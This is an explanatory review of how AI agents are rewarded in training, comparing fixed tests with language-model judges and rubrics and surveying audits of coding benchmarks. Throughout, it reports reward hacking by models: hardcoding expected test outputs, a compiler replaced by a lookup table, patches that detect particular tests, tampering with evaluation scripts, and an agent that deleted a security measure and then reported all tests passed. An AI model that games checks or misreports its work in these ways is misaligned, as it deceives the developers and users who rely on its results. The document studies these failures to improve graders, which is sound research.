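# Language-Model Judges of Task Intent as a Source of Reward in Agent Training

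## How a grader sets rewards, and what judging by purpose means

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, and training adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more common. Developers use this method to train AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps, for example by running commands and editing files. The policy is the model being trained, and the reward is the number that training is meant to increase.

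The grader can be a fixed check, which follows a set procedure without judgement, such as running the agent's program against a list of tests or comparing a final answer with an answer key. It can also be a judge, a second language model that reads the policy's work and grades it. A fixed check can apply only the letter of a task, meaning the exact terms in which its author wrote it down. People hope that judges can apply its purpose, meaning what the author wanted to achieve, but those who train models disagree about how well judges do this.

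Yu (2025), in the review *When AIs Judge AIs*, distinguishes judges that score one output at a time, judges that pick the better of two, and judges that go through a checklist of criteria, often called a rubric. Some judges are themselves agents and inspect every step of the policy's work as well as the result. On one set of coding tasks that Yu describes, such a judge disagreed with the majority vote of human graders 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a judge that saw only the final output.

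### The training loop

A common way to turn grades into training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching a model to solve mathematics problems. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question; in that paper the group had 64 members. The grader gives each answer a reward. The procedure then works out how far each reward stands above or below the rest of the group:

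adjustment = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive adjustment makes an answer more likely the next time a similar question comes up, and a negative adjustment makes it less likely. Every word of an answer gets the same adjustment, so a correct line in a rejected program becomes less likely along with the bad ones. To prevent abrupt changes, the method caps how much one update can gain by changing an answer's probability and penalizes the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself. With this method, the DeepSeekMath model's score on a standard set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

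The task enters the formula only through the reward, so if the grader scores a bad answer highly, the formula treats it exactly as it would a good one. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone actually wants, as passing tests is a stand-in for working software. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a study of GRPO on a small model, notes that when the grader is wrong, the reward is a proxy and training optimises the proxy. The result is reward hacking, in which reward rises without the work that the task was for. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as a hack when it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not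 intend it. An unintended action that scores badly is a mistake, and training will tend to remove it.

### Four programs and five tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a whole number n and returns a list of the prime numbers below n. Five tests check it, at n = 2, 10, 20, 30 and 100. The policy submits four programs.

The first program computes the primes by dividing each candidate by smaller numbers. The second stores only the five expected lists. It returns the matching list if it has one for n and an empty list otherwise, so it wrongly returns no primes for n = 50. The third also stores answers, but for a legitimate reason. It holds every prime below 10,000, returns those below n, and computes the rest if n is larger, which makes it much faster than the first program on ordinary inputs. The fourth is a genuine attempt with a bug that makes it count 1 as a prime.

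A fixed check that gives 1 for passing all five tests and 0 otherwise accepts the first three. A judge that identifies the purpose correctly accepts the first and the third. A clumsier judge that rejects any program with answers written into it accepts only the first. The table gives each reward, followed by the resulting GRPO adjustment for this group of four.

| Program | Fixed check | Judge that reads the purpose correctly | Judge that rejects all stored answers |
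|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the primes | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Stores the five expected answers | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Uses a table for speed | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Honest attempt with a bug | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) |

Under the fixed check, training encourages the fake and the real program equally, and it discourages the honest failure three times as strongly as it encourages either. If the group had contained only the first three programs, all would have scored 1 and every adjustment would have been zero, so the policy would have learned nothing from them.

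Models have written fakes like this one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows a program that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote after reinforcement learning. The program was supposed to compute a sum of squares, but it returned 6 for the first test input, 14 for the second and 0 for everything else. In *COBALT* (2026), a model asked to write a prime checker received faulty test feedback and wrote a function that treats 2 as not prime, with a comment explaining that this was to match the feedback.

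### The two errors

A grader can accept bad work, which is a false positive, or reject good work, which is a false negative. (Where the judge's job is to flag hacking, the usage flips, and a false positive is an honest output that the judge flags.)

The second program is a false positive of the fixed check. Keeping some tests hidden can help, and a hidden test at n = 50 would expose this program. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, holds back up to ten tests per problem. But hidden tests may fail an honest program that misses one odd case, and they may pass what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution, such as code that solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed guess for large ones.

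Fixed checks also produce false negatives. A program that returned the right primes as a set instead of a list would fail a strict comparison. Of the 154 problems in *EvilGenie*, nine had tests that either accepted only one of several valid outputs or contradicted the problem statement. On some of these, a program written without cheating had almost no chance of passing.

A judge can misread a stored table in either direction. It may take the third program for a cheat, or the second for an optimisation, particularly if the policy has added a comment about caching common inputs. The latter mistake gives the same rewards as the fixed check. The instructions that Gabor and colleagues gave their judge draw only a narrow distinction between the two. They class returning specific outputs for known test inputs, without solving the general problem, as true reward hacking. They list detecting test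 patterns and returning pre-computed answers as a potentially legitimate shortcut that "may be valid optimization". One real program was a borderline case. It computed the correct result and then compared it with known values, because the tests demanded a different number of decimal places each time. The judge flagged it, but the human reviewers ruled that it was not a hack, since it copied only the formatting.

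What counts as reward hacking is partly a choice. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), an agent may open and read the test file without penalty, but it is hacking if it writes the expected outputs into its code or edits the tests. A mechanical audit, rather than the judge, checks for edits. A judge with different instructions could treat reading the test file as suspect.

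How often each error occurs depends on what the grader checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which an answer-matching rule wrongly rejected 10.4% and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model grader wrongly accepted 33.6% and wrongly rejected 16.2%. These problems have definite answers, the kind of task that suits rules best. Tests of computer code, unlike the answer-matching rule, tend to err by accepting wrong programs.

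For errors that strike at random, the damage has a simple form. The training signal shrinks by a factor

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

so that a perfect grader has J = 1, a grader with J = 0 teaches nothing, and one below zero teaches the opposite of what its designer wanted. If the MATH-500 figures are rates of this kind, J is about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model. The policy would still learn from the second grader, only more slowly.

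Systematic grading errors are more dangerous than random ones because the policy can learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately made the grader accept wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they contained the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of problems right on the first try, against 85.6% with a sound grader. If a comment about caching can make a judge accept work it should reject, the judge has a systematic error, and its average accuracy before training would be a poor guide to the harm.

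### Letter and purpose

Legal philosophers have long studied the gap between what a rule's words cover and what the rule is for. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) compares the judgements of people and models using the example of a restaurant that bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing the customers. There are four possible cases, because a visit may or may not break the wording of the ban and may or may not defeat its purpose.

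| Visit | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A man brings his unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind man brings his well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A man brings his badly behaved monkey | No | Yes |
| Colleagues come for dinner with no animal | No | No |

The first and last visits are easy because every reading of the rule gives the same verdict. For the guide dog and the monkey, the verdict depends on the reading. Someone who goes by the rule's words turns away the guide dog and admits the monkey, while someone who goes by its purpose admits the guide dog and turns away the monkey.

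The four programs fit the same grid, with the five tests in place of the wording. The program that computes primes corresponds to the quiet dinner, and the one with the bug to the unruly dog. The program with five stored answers is a false positive for the fixed check and corresponds to the monkey, because it passes every test but defeats their purpose. The correct program that fails because it returned a set is a false negative and corresponds to the guide dog. A judge of purpose is worth having only to the extent that it classifies those two kinds of case better than the fixed check does.

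The judge must interpret its own instructions by their purpose, just as it is supposed to interpret the task. If those instructions forbid hardcoded answers, the speed table violates their wording but not their purpose. The verdict may also depend on facts outside the code, such as why the author set the task. The same table of ready-made primes is welcome if the author wants a fast function for a working program, but it defeats the purpose if the exercise is meant to test whether the agent can devise an algorithm.

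Courts face this problem with statutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), a guide for the United States Congress, two theories dominate. Purposivists hold that a court should prefer the reading that advances the statute's purpose, while textualists hold that it should confine itself mainly to the text. Both camps generally want to carry out what the legislature meant, but they disagree about the best evidence of it. The standard example is whether a law that says "No vehicles in the park" applies to an ambulance that comes for an injured visitor.

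A language-model judge that supplies reward has a job much like that of a court that reads statutes by their purpose. Both must decide whether conduct satisfies a text whose writer may not have foreseen the case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) draws this comparison for training methods in which a model grades answers against written principles. It also points out that courts follow earlier rulings, higher courts review lower ones, and legislatures leave records of what they were trying to do, while training pipelines have no comparable safeguards. A judge told to "minimize harm" may therefore count only physical injury in one case and include hurt feelings in the next. Another difference is that a litigant gets one hearing, or a few on appeal, while a policy may submit dozens of answers to the same question and shift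 towards those that earned the most reward.

### Where the positions part

Some researchers conclude that reward should come from fixed checks wherever a task allows it, and that effort should go into better tests. Others favor judges constrained by a standard, but disagree about whether that standard should be a rubric for each task, a set of general written principles, or the law. Still others object to all of these proposals, arguing that a judge is only another proxy, which the policy will learn to exploit as it exploits tests.

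Much of this disagreement depends on three questions that experiments can address. The first is whether language models can judge by purpose at all, so that they admit the guide dog and turn away the monkey for the right reasons, and do as well in new cases. The second is whether judges in practice catch the gaming that tests miss without rejecting too much honest work. The third is whether their verdicts remain reliable during training. A judge may grade a fixed set of programs very well and still fail once a policy has learned, over thousands of attempts, what the judge will accept.

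## The case for fixed checks

Supporters of fixed checks argue that they suit the scale of training, in which the policy makes many attempts at each of thousands of tasks and every attempt needs a score. Scoring with a test suite or an answer key takes little more compute than running code, and on an unchanged machine the same work gets the same score every time. A persuasive comment in the code may sway a language-model judge, but it has no effect on a fixed check. When a test is wrong, an engineer can correct the faulty line and rescore all the earlier attempts, but nobody can correct a language model's misjudgement that way.

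*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares graders by scalability (whether scores are cheap enough for training), faithfulness (how much of the user's intent a score reflects) and robustness (whether the grader stays accurate while the policy learns to exploit it). It rates unit tests as scalable and fairly robust, but covering only "a thin layer of intent". It rates language-model judges as scalable and faithful but open to exploitation as the policy gets stronger, and human experts as faithful and robust but too slow and expensive. The case for tests is that their signal, though narrow, is more robust during training.

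### Why tests worked in mathematics and code

The answer to a competition math problem is usually a number or a short expression, and wrong reasoning seldom leads to it, so checking against an answer key rarely rewards bad work. The policy can also use any method, so the task's author only needs to know the answer.

A coding task can have many correct solutions, but programmers had been writing tests for decades before anyone trained a model on them. The Qwen Team's pipeline turns existing tests into training tasks. It takes a pull request (a proposed change to a shared software project) that fixed a reported problem, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its earlier state. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. If they do not, an agent revises the checking script and tries again. The policy gets the broken project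 and a description of the problem, and its reward depends only on whether its code passes the tests.

Developers can also use tests to select examples for a model to imitate. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was fine-tuned on 5,016 agent runs selected because they passed the tests. The model then solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects.

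### Work that passes and should not

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models gamed their tasks more often after this kind of training. They compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning that included verifiable rewards on mathematics and code. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in programming tasks and 43% in the others. Some of the models had also learned from reward models, which are trained graders rather than fixed checks, so fixed checks may not explain the whole increase.

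Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests can diverge from doing the task. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite that checks features one at a time. A held-out suite, which the agent never sees, combines the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both suites, so a sound solution should too. The measure is a subtraction:

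gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the quality of their programs. One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. Zhao and colleagues report that the gap grows by 28 percentage points (27 in their detailed results) for every tenfold increase in program size. That slope describes the 90th percentile of gaps rather than the typical run, and size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines.

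The most blatant case came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure kept the candidate with the higher visible score. Zhao and colleagues trained no model, but GRPO would also have favored the table, since its updates depend only on the score.

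Deliberate cheating of this sort was rare. Far more often, an agent built each feature separately and never made them work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is a harsh term for an honest failure to integrate a database's features. The term matters little for training, because the half-integrated database earns full reward either way. It matters more when choosing a remedy, because a search for cheating would not flag that database.

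Rajan tested for the same weakness in repairs to existing software. He asked models to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the problem, then ran each patch that passed alongside the human fix to check for differences in behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. One patch checked whether two particular test functions were running and changed its behaviour only for them.

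These attacks were made on request. To learn how often tests reward bad work when no one has asked for an attack, Rajan examined 873 runs from SWE-agent-LM's training data. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes that had passed. Two more model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the labels. On this evidence, most rewarded patches were acceptable. Rajan also cites a preregistered GRPO experiment on short Python problems, in which leaky tests made a difference of 0.20 points on held-out problems, but he makes no claim of his own about the effect on training.

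Agents can also pass by finding the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from Xiaomi, describes agents that downloaded a file already containing the published fix. A test of the final program cannot detect this, because the program is correct. In the Qwen Team's training runs, agents passed 60.0% of the time overall and 72.3% when they had retrieved a solution. After the team had hardened the environment, agents passed 41.5% of the time when they tried to tamper with the evaluation scripts.

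### Work that fails and should not

OpenAI published two audits in 2026 that found the opposite error. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems. OpenAI chose the problems that were hardest for models, so this rate does not apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark. But even if the other 362 were flawless, about one problem in six would be faulty.

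In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One task was to write a tool for reading Python's type annotations. Its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description did not mention. One description reported a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

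A strict test of this kind discourages honest work and also rewards a policy that can recall the original fix. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem statements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

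OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by software agents and a researcher marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers marked 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. The engineers named thin test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

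Both are benchmarks rather than training sets, but developers draw training tasks from the same kind of source. Among its own candidate tasks, the Qwen Team found instructions that referred to private chat discussions and tests that expected a typo in the output.

### Building better checks

Defenders of fixed checks answer that these are faults in particular tests, which people can repair. The simplest repair is to hide some of the tests from the agent. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, add that whoever writes those tests should not have seen the program, since an agent that misreads a specification will write tests that confirm its misreading. They planted 46 faults in three small software services and compared tests written by the programs' author with tests written by a model in a fresh context. The fresh-context tests caught more of the faults and were rarely wrong.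 Using a model from a different company brought no further gain.

In their scheme the agent never receives the hidden tests, only an example input that breaks its program. Reinforcement learning makes the tests harder to keep secret, because if the hidden suite sets the reward, every score gives the policy some information about it. Writing more tests does not always help either. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler widened by 25 points.

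Faulty tests can also be found and replaced one by one, and Rajan's audit shows why defenders of fixed checks want code rather than a model to decide whether a repair has worked. Models wrote new tests to block the bad patches, but 61.9% of those tests also rejected the correct fix. A judge then reported that seven tasks had been repaired, when only one had. It is better to run each new test and keep it only if the human fix passes and the bad patch fails. Rajan used this rule to obtain working tests for 290 of 324 bad patches in SWE-agent-LM's training data.

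According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, and he still found wrong patches that passed for 23 of 100 tasks he sampled afterwards. Discarding bad tasks before training takes less work. The Qwen Team used a language model to inspect each task and filter out bad ones, and the policy then scored higher on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third.

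### SpecGuard

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) checks tasks for conflicts before any agent attempts them. A task is conflicted when no program could satisfy both its description and its tests. Agents given such a task often cheat instead of reporting the problem. In one example, a corrupted test led an agent to delete a security measure that the task had asked it to preserve, and the agent then reported that all tests passed.

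SpecGuard works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the description and the existing code, without access to the tests, and writes a formal specification of the intended behaviour. It writes in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program can check proofs.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, with instructions not to correct them.
3. A third agent writes a connector, which feeds each test's input to the specification and compares the result with what the test demands.
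4. If they disagree, Lean checks a proof that no program f can satisfy both:

   ¬∃f : Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

One task was to make Django, a toolkit for building websites, print years with four digits. A corrupted test required year 1 to appear as 001. The specification, written without access to that test, gave 0001, and Lean verified the conflict. SpecGuard can also report a conflict based on a failed comparison without a complete proof, or return "inconclusive" when it cannot connect a test to the specification.

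Biyani and Dvijotham ran it on 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the description. The best detection rate was 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5 in all three roles, and the best certification rate was 51.1%, with GPT-5.6 Sol. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge on the same tasks, giving it access to the code and the tests and taking the majority of five verdicts.

| GPT-5.6 Sol used as | Conflicts detected | Conflicts declared sound | Inconclusive | Sound tasks wrongly flagged |
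|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 57.0% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Judge | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's advantage is that it seldom labeled a conflicted task sound, because it returned no verdict on a third of them. A developer who also set aside the inconclusive tasks would exclude about 92% of the conflicted tasks but lose roughly 24% of the sound ones. That loss may be acceptable for training, since tasks are plentiful. On 22 real conflicts from public software projects, SpecGuard detected nine, labeled one sound and left twelve undecided.

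Anyone can also recheck a certificate without trusting the model. But it proves only that the two Lean texts contradict each other, not that they match the originals. Biyani and Dvijotham had 60 certificates audited by hand; 52 were faithful, two were weak and six were spurious. In one task the connector returned "fail" whatever the test required, so Lean accepted a valid proof that had nothing to do with the test.

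SpecGuard also covers only some of the problems described above. It would not flag the five tests of the prime-number function, which accept a program that stores five answers, because the tests do not contradict the task. Requiring a function named `get_annotation` is not a conflict under its definition either, because a program could use that name and still do what the description asks.

### Where fixed checks run out

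Many tasks have no fixed check to improve. The Qwen Team uses tests for repairs to existing software, but it uses judges with rubrics for web pages, where appearance and ease of use matter. One of these judges operates the page in a browser. For long projects, whose specifications leave most choices open, the team uses an agent that inspects the finished code. OpenAI uses trained human reviewers to grade its GDPVal benchmark of professional work.

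Even where tests exist, judging their quality takes interpretation. SpecGuard treats the task description as authoritative, and a language model has to interpret it before Lean can check anything. This moves the judgement to before training, where people can inspect it and the policy cannot influence it, but a wrong reading would still produce a wrong verdict. In 51 of the 349 altered tasks, the disputed test concerned behaviour that the description never mentioned, so the description could not settle whether the test was right. One description dealt with stacking matrices, while the altered test concerned a number in a matrix product. SpecGuard correctly returned "inconclusive", since nothing in the description determined that number.

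## The case for scoring by rubric

When a task description leaves something open, supporters of rubrics decide in advance what its author would have wanted and write it down. For each task, they list what a good answer must contain and how much each item counts, and a judge then marks each item as met or not met. People can read and correct the list before training begins, and the judge answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training a research agent with rubrics, argues that concrete items also reduce the effect of a judge's biases and make scores more consistent from one run to the next.

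### How a task becomes a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied the idea to questions in medicine and science. They wanted something between fixed checks, which need a definite answer, and reward models trained on human preferences, which tend to pick up superficial features such as an answer's length.

A language model writes the rubric. It receives the question and a reference answer, and its instructions ask for 7 to 20 items, each one sentence long and clear to a reader without expert knowledge. Every item belongs to one of four categories:

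- Essential items are facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid (5 points).
- Important items cover key reasoning and completeness (3 or 4 points).
- Optional items reward helpful extras (1 or 2 points).
- Pitfall items describe common mistakes (−1 or −2 points).

GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. The rubrics in both sets average 7.5 items per question, close to the minimum.

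One of the medical questions concerns a man of 65 kilograms whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (the unit for such doses). The reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is itself dangerous. A fixed check could look for the number 150. The rubric has seven items, and four of them are enough to show how it works:

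- The answer applies the formula correctly (Essential, 5).
- It recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours (Essential, 5).
- It explains that the first dose corrects the problem only partly, to avoid complications (Important, 4).
- It fails to mention the risk of overcorrection (Pitfall, −1).

### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the one they call explicit, the judge marks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

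reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. An answer that shows the formula and recommends 150, but neither explains the partial dose nor warns of overcorrection, earns

(5 + 5 + 0 − 1) ÷ (5 + 5 + 4 − 1) = 9 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.69

An answer that does everything right earns 14 ÷ 13, more than 1, because the negative weight reduces the denominator. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by rewording the pitfalls as positive statements ("mentions the risk of overcorrection"). They also gave every item in a category the same weight: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. The table applies both sets of weights to four possible answers and adds a fixed check for the right dose alone. The figures in brackets are the GRPO adjustments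 for this group of four.

| Answer | Negative pitfall | Weights used in training | Fixed check on the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, 150, explanation and warning | 1.08 (+1.51) | 1.00 (+1.60) | 1 (+0.58) |
| Formula and 150, nothing else | 0.69 (+0.30) | 0.56 (+0.09) | 1 (+0.58) |
| 150, nothing else | 0.31 (−0.90) | 0.28 (−0.85) | 1 (+0.58) |
| Formula, then recommends all 780 at once | 0.31 (−0.90) | 0.28 (−0.85) | 0 (−1.73) |

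The rubric distinguishes a full answer from a bare one, which the fixed check cannot do. But it gives the last two answers the same reward, although one recommends a safe dose and the other makes the mistake the reference answer warns against. The instructions for writing rubrics define an Essential item as one without which the answer is invalid, but adding up the item scores does not enforce this.

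Replacing the penalty for a pitfall with an equal bonus for avoiding it doesn't change any adjustment GRPO makes, and neither does dividing by the total weight. All the answers in a group share one rubric, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by its spread, which cancels both changes. The new weights do change the adjustments, because the overcorrection item originally counted a fifth as much as an Essential item and in training counted nine tenths as much.

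Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that a weighted sum can give the same reward to different patterns of verdicts, and that the fixed points assigned to each criterion reflect how much it ought to count, not how well it separates the policy's current answers. Their alternative, taken from the statistics of examinations, estimates one underlying quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, allowing for how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A small network predicts both properties from the text of the question and the criterion. The method assumes that all the criteria measure a single quality, which is doubtful for a rubric that scores both whether a dose is safe and whether a calculation is shown.

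In the other method, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. With 16 answers per question and 7.5 criteria per rubric, implicit scoring takes 16 judgements per question, compared with about 120 for explicit scoring. It also gave the best results, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. This slightly weakens the argument that rubrics keep the judge to narrow questions, since in the more successful version the judge decides how to weigh the criteria.

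The literal wording of a rubric can also miss the purpose of the question. One of the science questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. Its reference answer is a single sentence, so the model that wrote the rubric had to work out what else a good answer should contain. The question misspells "emulsifiers" as "immulcifiers", and the rubric awards 4 points for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. A pitfall item in the same rubric, with a weight of −1, is worded as a requirement that the answer avoid a certain mistake. Read literally, it takes a point away from every answer that avoids the mistake. The positive weights used in training would have corrected this.

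### What the experiments compared

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Besides the two rubric methods, they trained policies on three other rewards. In the simplest, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 with no guidance. In another, it also had the reference answer for comparison. The last used the same four generic criteria for every question: correct, complete, concise and useful.

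Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The implicit rubric method did best overall, with gains over the unguided judge of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, according to the abstract published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%.

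These figures show that a judge with a rubric trains a better policy than a judge without one. The paper has no baseline trained on a fixed check, so it doesn't establish whether a judge trains a better policy than a fixed check would. The instructions for writing rubrics mention answer options such as "(B)", which suggests that some training questions were multiple choice. For that part of the data, the paper could have included a baseline graded with an answer key.

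The 7% result, on GPQA-Diamond, depends less on the training judge than the HealthBench result does. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in training and also applied HealthBench's rubrics, so a policy that had only learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would have gained on HealthBench too. GPQA-Diamond is graded against an answer key, and another model, GPT-4o, is used only when software cannot find the chosen option in the response. Gunjal and colleagues averaged ten runs for each policy and shuffled the order of the options.

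A second team also found gains on tests with answer keys. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* describes training with rubrics drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and a judge that could consult source material the policy never saw. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved on two mathematics benchmarks and two versions of GPQA, none of which came from the training documents. Because the comparison is with the model before this training, it too doesn't show how well a fixed check would have worked.

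Part of the rubrics' advantage over the unguided judge may come from extra information rather than from their form, because the model that wrote them had seen the reference answers and the unguided judge had not. Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others, which makes it possible to roughly separate the two effects.

| Source of training signal | HealthBench score |
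|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge gives one unguided rating | 23.9% |
| Judge gives one rating and sees the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that has not seen the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by humans | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that has seen the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge the reference answer closes about two thirds of the gap between the unguided judge and the best rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method was significantly better than a judge with a reference answer, but the difference in these figures is 0.3 points. The better rubrics add another three or four points. In the last two rows, rubrics written by a model did at least as well as rubrics written by people, so the cost of expert time need not limit the method if good reference answers exist.

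The generic criteria did worse than the rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires and where answers to it usually go wrong. The result is their main evidence for writing out the purpose of each task separately. The detail within each rubric mattered less. Policies trained on Essential items alone scored 34.9%, against 37.2% with the full rubric. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and removing the category labels raised it slightly, to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because a model struggles to predict which mistakes another model will make.

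### Smaller judges

Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether rubrics let developers use small, cheap judges. They took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each, for instance by removing a safety warning. A judge scored well if it rated the original above the worse version. Rubrics improved judges of every size, and the smallest improved most.

They also trained policies with four different judges. Rubrics helped most with Qwen-7B as the judge, raising the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. The gains did not fall steadily as judges grew, since rubrics added 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. These results are good evidence that rubrics help the weakest judge. The claim that rubrics make the choice of judge unimportant is less well supported, because policies trained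 with them still differed by 2.9 points between the best judge and the worst, compared with 3.4 points without them.

### Vetoes, and rubrics that training improves

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, applied the method to creative writing and conversation. Their team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, collected more than 10,000 rubrics, some for a single question and others for a whole type of task. They also used scoring rules other than the weighted sum. A veto cancels the rest of the reward when an answer fails a critical item, so a veto on the bicarbonate dose would leave the 780 answer with no reward. Another rule gives diminishing credit for further improvement on one item, which encourages the policy to improve on the others.

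Training took two stages, because the policy often did worse overall when it learned strict instruction-following and open-ended writing together. The first stage used checks that a program can run along with fixed rubrics, and the second moved on to creative tasks with rubrics for individual questions. With just over 5,000 training examples, the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model across seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. Much of that gain came from Judgemark V2, where the score rose by 13 points, compared with an average of 3.9 on the other six. The score on IFEval, which tests explicit instructions that a program can verify, fell by 1.9 points.

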